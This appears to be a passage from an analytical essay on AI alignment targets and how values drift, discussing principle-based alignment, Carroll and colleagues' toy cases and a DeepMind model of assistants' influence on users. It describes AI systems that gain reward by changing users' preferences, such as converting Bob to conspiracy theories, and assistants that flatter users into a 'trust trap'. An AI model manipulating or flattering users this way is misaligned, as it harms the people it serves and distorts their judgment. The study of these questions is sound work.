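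The remaining option is to align AI to principles. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality. In his 2025 talk *A Matter of Principle?*, on an account he developed with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel emphasizes procedure. He argues that those who deploy an AI system owe a justification to the people it affects, and that principles produced by a fair process can provide one.

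*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of one such procedure, with 2,508 participants. Some participants had to choose a principle for an AI system without knowing what their own position would be. They chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than participants who knew their position, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk did.

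People can rerun a procedure when conditions change, so it can outlast any particular answer, but the new answer will reflect the new participants. If concern for fairness faded, people behind the same veil of ignorance might choose quite different principles, or might no longer see why they should choose from behind it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that Gabriel and Keeling only move the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but a process may be easier to agree on, since people who disagree about nearly everything often agree on how to hold an election.

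Drift can also enter through changes in how people interpret the same principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that a substantial part of the data from people rating AI answers involves cases where the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. In those cases, somebody has to judge what the principles mean, and that judgment can change over time. A headmaster in 1900 and one today could both sincerely promise to treat children with respect, but only the first would think caning was compatible with that promise.

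### The moving-target argument

The worry about following present wishes has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI system follows whatever people want at the time.
2. What people want will change greatly.
3. The system helps to cause the change.
4. Nothing in the target corrects a change for the worse.
5. So a system that is faithful throughout may end up serving values its makers would reject, even after hearing the case for them.

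People's values could drift a long way without anyone deceiving them. They might first ask their assistants to settle quarrels with the neighbours, then to spare them the irritation that starts the quarrels, and later to arrange life so that neighbours never need to meet. Each generation might approve of the next step after careful thought. If values could be placed on a 100-point scale and every generation would endorse a shift of up to 5 points, values could move 50 points in ten generations, although the first generation would have accepted only 5.

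The first premise holds only for some alignment targets. The second is plausible for norms that take daily effort, but much less plausible for attachments such as love for one's children, unless people start to alter their own desires.

The third premise isn't strictly necessary, because a system that follows people's wishes will follow them as they change, whatever causes the change. But the problem is worse if the premise is true, since an AI system could speed the change up or push it towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system's actions can alter the values by which people later judge it. For example, everyday dealings with AI might gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own, and they would then approve of systems that their parents would have thought reckless.

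The argument depends most on its fourth premise. In the past, bad consequences helped correct people's values, though often slowly. Abundance would weaken those consequences, and an alignment target based on present wishes provides no substitute for them.

Even if all the premises hold, the argument doesn't show that the later values would be worse. A slave-owning society that built such a system would also have been horrified by where it led, but that would have been no reason to stop. The argument does show that following people's present wishes offers no protection if their values go wrong, and ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. Großmann argues that researchers should judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, since almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. A system that followed each generation's wishes exactly would pass every test by that standard.

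### How a helpful system could change its users

Carroll and colleagues work out when an AI system would gain by changing people. In their framework, how a person scores an event depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The system's makers therefore have to decide which state's scores count.

Suppose an AI system tries to maximise the sum of the scores a person gives at each moment. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one the system shows him −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Over three or more rounds, the system gets the highest total by converting him and continuing to show him conspiracy theories, even though he objected at the start. Companies use a very similar target when they train a recommendation system to maximise clicks over time.

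If the system counts only the original Bob's scores, it no longer has that incentive, but another problem arises. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his tastes, it will keep him one, and will try to win him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight possible targets and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
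|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Later changes of mind count for nothing |
| The person they would have become without AI | The system can't help anyone improve on that |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how they change | The system can often do very little |
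| The person at the very next moment | Delayed harm goes unnoticed |
| An ideal version of the person | Somebody has to choose the ideal |
| Every version of the person that the system could bring about | A single dissenting version can block everything |

Yudkowsky's proposal belongs in the row for an ideal version of the person. Even a well-chosen ideal can have odd results. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system designed to fulfill that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

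These are toy cases with made-up scores. They prove that a target can reward unwanted influence, but they don't measure how often real systems exert it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Would a wise system avoid the trap?

One reply to the moving-target argument is that people's deepest values don't change much. On this view, learning a fact can change how someone pursues a goal, but not the goal itself. A woman who wants every creature to be spared pain may start to care about lobsters when she learns that they can feel it, but her ultimate value stays the same. If so, much of what looks like a change in values is people correcting mistakes, and an AI that served their ultimate values would have a steady target.

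This describes how an ideal reasoner might behave. Most of the changes abundance could bring would happen in other ways, such as children growing up to admire different people than their parents did. Learning new facts may also change ultimate values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to cast doubt on them. Someone who learned that her distrust of strangers was a leftover defence against disease might stop endorsing it. Defenders of the reply could say that distrust was never one of her ultimate values, but if they say this about every value that changes, no evidence could count against them.

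Others reply that a highly capable AI would anticipate the feedback loop. It would understand that people's wishes are vague and easily influenced, and would not simply let the future go to waste. At the very least, it could cure diseases, make the world much better by present standards, and then switch itself off.

But a system whose only goal was to satisfy people's wishes at each moment could predict the whole course of the drift and still have no reason to prevent it, because everyone would be satisfied along the way. If it did step in, its makers must have given it some further goal, such as respecting what people would want on reflection. The reply therefore works only against one choice of target, and leaves open how to specify a better one.

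A bolder reply is to accept the danger and recommend value lock-in, which means fixing one set of values so that they are very hard to change later. On this view, if we care about honesty and kindness, we shouldn't let our descendants lose them by accident, so AI should protect what people value now as soon as it is powerful enough.

Every generation could have made the same case for lock-in. A full lock-in would remove the risk of losing good values, but it would almost certainly keep some bad ones. In 1800, it would have preserved slavery in much of the world. If safety helps people extend moral concern to outsiders, just before abundance would be a particularly bad time to lock values in. People today also have few settled views about copying minds or redesigning children, so relying on their values would produce naive answers to some of the largest questions ahead. And whoever controlled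 the system at that moment would be choosing for everyone who came later.

### A model of people and their assistants

Lock-in could also happen without anyone choosing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models this. In the model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of their values. Conditions in the world favour certain values, and these conditions gradually change.

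At each step, the person's values move a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit current conditions, because people learn from consequences. They also move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, because the assistant influences its user. The assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the person's actual values. The best-suited values move a distance v. (The full model adds influence from friends and small random changes.)

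If conditions keep moving in one direction, everyone eventually follows at the same speed but some distance behind. The assistant trails the person by v/λ, since that is the gap at which closing a fraction λ of it covers a distance v. The person also has to cover v at each step. Learning from consequences supplies w times the person's lag, while the assistant pulls back by α times v/λ. Setting these equal gives

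lag = (α + λ)v / (λw).

With Tomašev and colleagues' standard parameters (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the lag is 0.08, so people's values suit the conditions of 40 steps ago. Without AI influence, the lag would be 0.04, or 20 steps. The model doesn't specify how long a step is, but if it were a month, the assistant would put people's values about 20 months further behind.

Users would hardly notice, because the gap between person and assistant is only 0.02. In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their own values, so they would turn to this one 99.8 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap because a person and an assistant who agree with each other can fall behind the world together. An assistant that flatters its user makes the trap harder to escape by hiding even that small gap.

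A sudden change in conditions is worse. In one simulation, the best-suited values jumped by 1.5. People under weak AI influence (α = 0.1) soon adapted, but those under strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted for the remaining 120 steps and kept relying on assistants that agreed with them. The model's equations imply that they would eventually recover. With the standard λ and w, they would take about 80 steps to cover half the distance, compared with 25 under weak influence and 14 without AI.

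Tomašev and colleagues also prove that in their model any constant level of AI influence leaves people worse off, and that more influence is always worse. This follows almost directly from the model's setup. The assistant has only information about what its user used to value, so it can only pull the user towards the past. A real assistant could warn a father that his daughter was lonely, or tell a town that its new school wasn't working. That would help people learn from consequences, and the benefit might easily outweigh the harm from pulling them towards their old values.

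The model's most important assumption is that current conditions define the best values. It therefore treats any lag in adapting as bad, though a lag is only bad if the world is moving in a good direction. If the world began to reward cruelty, people who adapted quickly would score well in the model, and those whose assistants held them back would score badly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and give the erosion of human rights as a case where a strong anchor to the past could protect people.

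### Abundance as weaker feedback

Tomašev and colleagues do not apply their model to abundance, so what follows extends it. If machines keep everyone fed and safe, people suffer less from holding values that don't suit their conditions, and so have less to learn from. In the model this is a fall in w, and the table shows what happens if w falls to a tenth of its standard value. The last row uses a version of the model in which people get some of their information about the world through the assistant, whose account reflects their old values.

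| | w = 0.05 | w = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Standard AI influence | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Standard AI influence, with half of feedback coming through the assistant | 0.18 | 1.62 |

A lag of 0.8 is as large as the jump Tomašev and colleagues used in one experiment to represent a sudden, severe shock, but here it would build up through slow change alone. The gap between person and assistant would still be 0.02, because it doesn't depend on w. People would therefore trust their assistants exactly as much as before, even though they would lag ten times as far behind.

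How bad this would be depends on why w fell. If people learn less because mistakes hurt less, a large lag, like the outdated habits of Rogers's copiers, does little harm unless the machines fail. In the model, someone with a lag of 0.8 gets 28 percent of the benefit of perfectly suited values. She would get 88 percent if unsuitable values did a tenth as much damage.

If people learn less because machines hide the consequences of their choices, the harm is immediate. A couple might raise a son who cannot bear to be contradicted, while his AI companions keep him cheerful enough that nobody notices a problem. His loneliness would be as real as in a poorer world, but his parents would not see the signs that something was wrong.

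In one version of the model, society itself can also change more slowly, because institutions and customs move towards what people already believe. If they do so at a rate of 0.05, the standard settings imply that society changes at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce, or a third of that speed with AI influence. With w at a tenth of its usual value, society would change at about a twentieth of the speed produced by outside pressure alone. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect "double stagnation". It is closer to lock-in than the lag is, because people who lag still change as fast as the world around them.

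So in this model values barely move when feedback is weak, which is nearly the opposite of what the moving-target argument predicts. If w fell to zero, only small random changes would remain. On a scale from −1 to 1, a person's position on any one value would typically shift by about 0.1 in 10,000 steps without AI or friends. A standard assistant would halve that by pulling the person part of the way back each time.

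The two predictions differ because Tomašev and colleagues' assistant draws people back towards the values they already held, while the system that converted Bob draws them towards whatever scores well. Real products could do both, since a company might gain from agreeing with its users on religion while steadily increasing their appetite for its videos. Under abundance, some values might then stay fixed while others drift.

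### Remedies and their costs

A remedy for frozen values can make drift worse, and the reverse.

The obvious protection against drift is a fixed set of principles, which a company can write down and train its systems to follow whatever users come to want. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is an example, though Tomašev and colleagues note that it leaves much to the system's judgment, because rigid rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. A system that uses judgment copes better with change, but drift can also affect it in more ways.

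Anchors can also make people more alike. Suppose two communities live in conditions that suit opposite values, at +1 and −1, and every assistant leans towards a constitution at 0 as strongly as towards its own user's values. At the model's standard settings, and with no contact between the communities, each community's values would move halfway to 0. With w at a tenth of its usual value, they would move 91 percent of the way. Whoever writes the constitution therefore has far more power over what people come to value when consequences teach them little.

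Anchoring an AI to fixed values does less damage if only a few are fixed. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" suggests fixing only a few prohibitions, such as a ban on changes that people couldn't later undo, and leaving everything else open. That wouldn't stop people's values from drifting slowly if every step was reversible and nobody wanted to go back.

The natural way to reduce lag is to update models faster. Companies now train models on ratings that people gave at one time, and the models don't adjust by themselves as opinions change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. In the DeepMind model, raising the update rate λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the lag from 0.08 to 0.044, which removes nearly all of the AI's share of the lag.

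But a system that updates quickly will follow a fad or successful manipulation just as quickly. Tomašev and colleagues warn that quick updating might also make values swing back and forth. Updating also doesn't help people whom a system has already changed. If engineers asked Bob again after his conversion, he would say he wanted more conspiracy theories.

One possible compromise is to count several generations' wishes at once. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes the same problem for individuals, such as someone deciding whether to adopt a child when her values may change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's answer is to weigh the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. For a society, averaging over the past mostly delays the change. A system that followed the average of the last fifty years' wishes would respond to a steady shift 25 years late,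 but it would still follow the shift in full. Giving weight to future people's wishes is riskier, because a system could score well by making those people easy to please.

Companies could also limit how much their systems influence people. One method is to train a system to consider only immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing someone over months. This removes some bad incentives but leaves others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, for example, while a system that considered later results would also account for the loss of users' trust. Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, which allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the believer and the sceptic disagree about everything the system could do, so it may end up doing nothing.

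Strict limits would also rule out influence that people want. A good teacher changes what her pupils care about, and a therapist may change what a patient wants from life. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a whole society. Researchers can compare people with and without an assistant, but once AI is part of every school and workplace, nobody will know what values would have been without it.

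A more selective approach is to judge the change itself. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Suppose an AI tutor teaches a boy to love mathematics, while an AI companion teaches him to distrust his friends. We could ask whether each AI told him the truth, whether he could easily have stopped using it, and whether its maker profited from the change. By these tests, the tutor's influence would probably count as legitimate and the companion's as illegitimate.

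Such tests fit the problem best, but the standards of the judges who apply them can also drift. Because the judges examine one change at a time, they could also approve every step in a series of changes whose total effect the first generation would have rejected. A court could guard against this by comparing proposed changes with the standards of both the living and people long dead, but the more weight it gave the dead, the closer it would come to lock-in.

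The remaining option is to preserve variety, so that no single drift or mistake affects everyone. In the DeepMind model, contact between groups erodes their differences unless consequences keep renewing them. At the standard settings, two communities suited to opposite values keep a third of their difference, and with w at a tenth of its usual value they keep about 5 percent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest constitutions with different principles for different settings. A society that had lost the habit of settling its own disputes could then relearn it from neighbours who had kept it.

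Preserving variety among communities has benefits, but it would also protect some that treat women or dissenters badly. In those communities, AI assistants that faithfully served local values would help leaders continue this treatment. Outsiders could insist that members be free to leave. That would protect many people, but those who moved between communities would also spread new ideas and slowly make the communities more alike.
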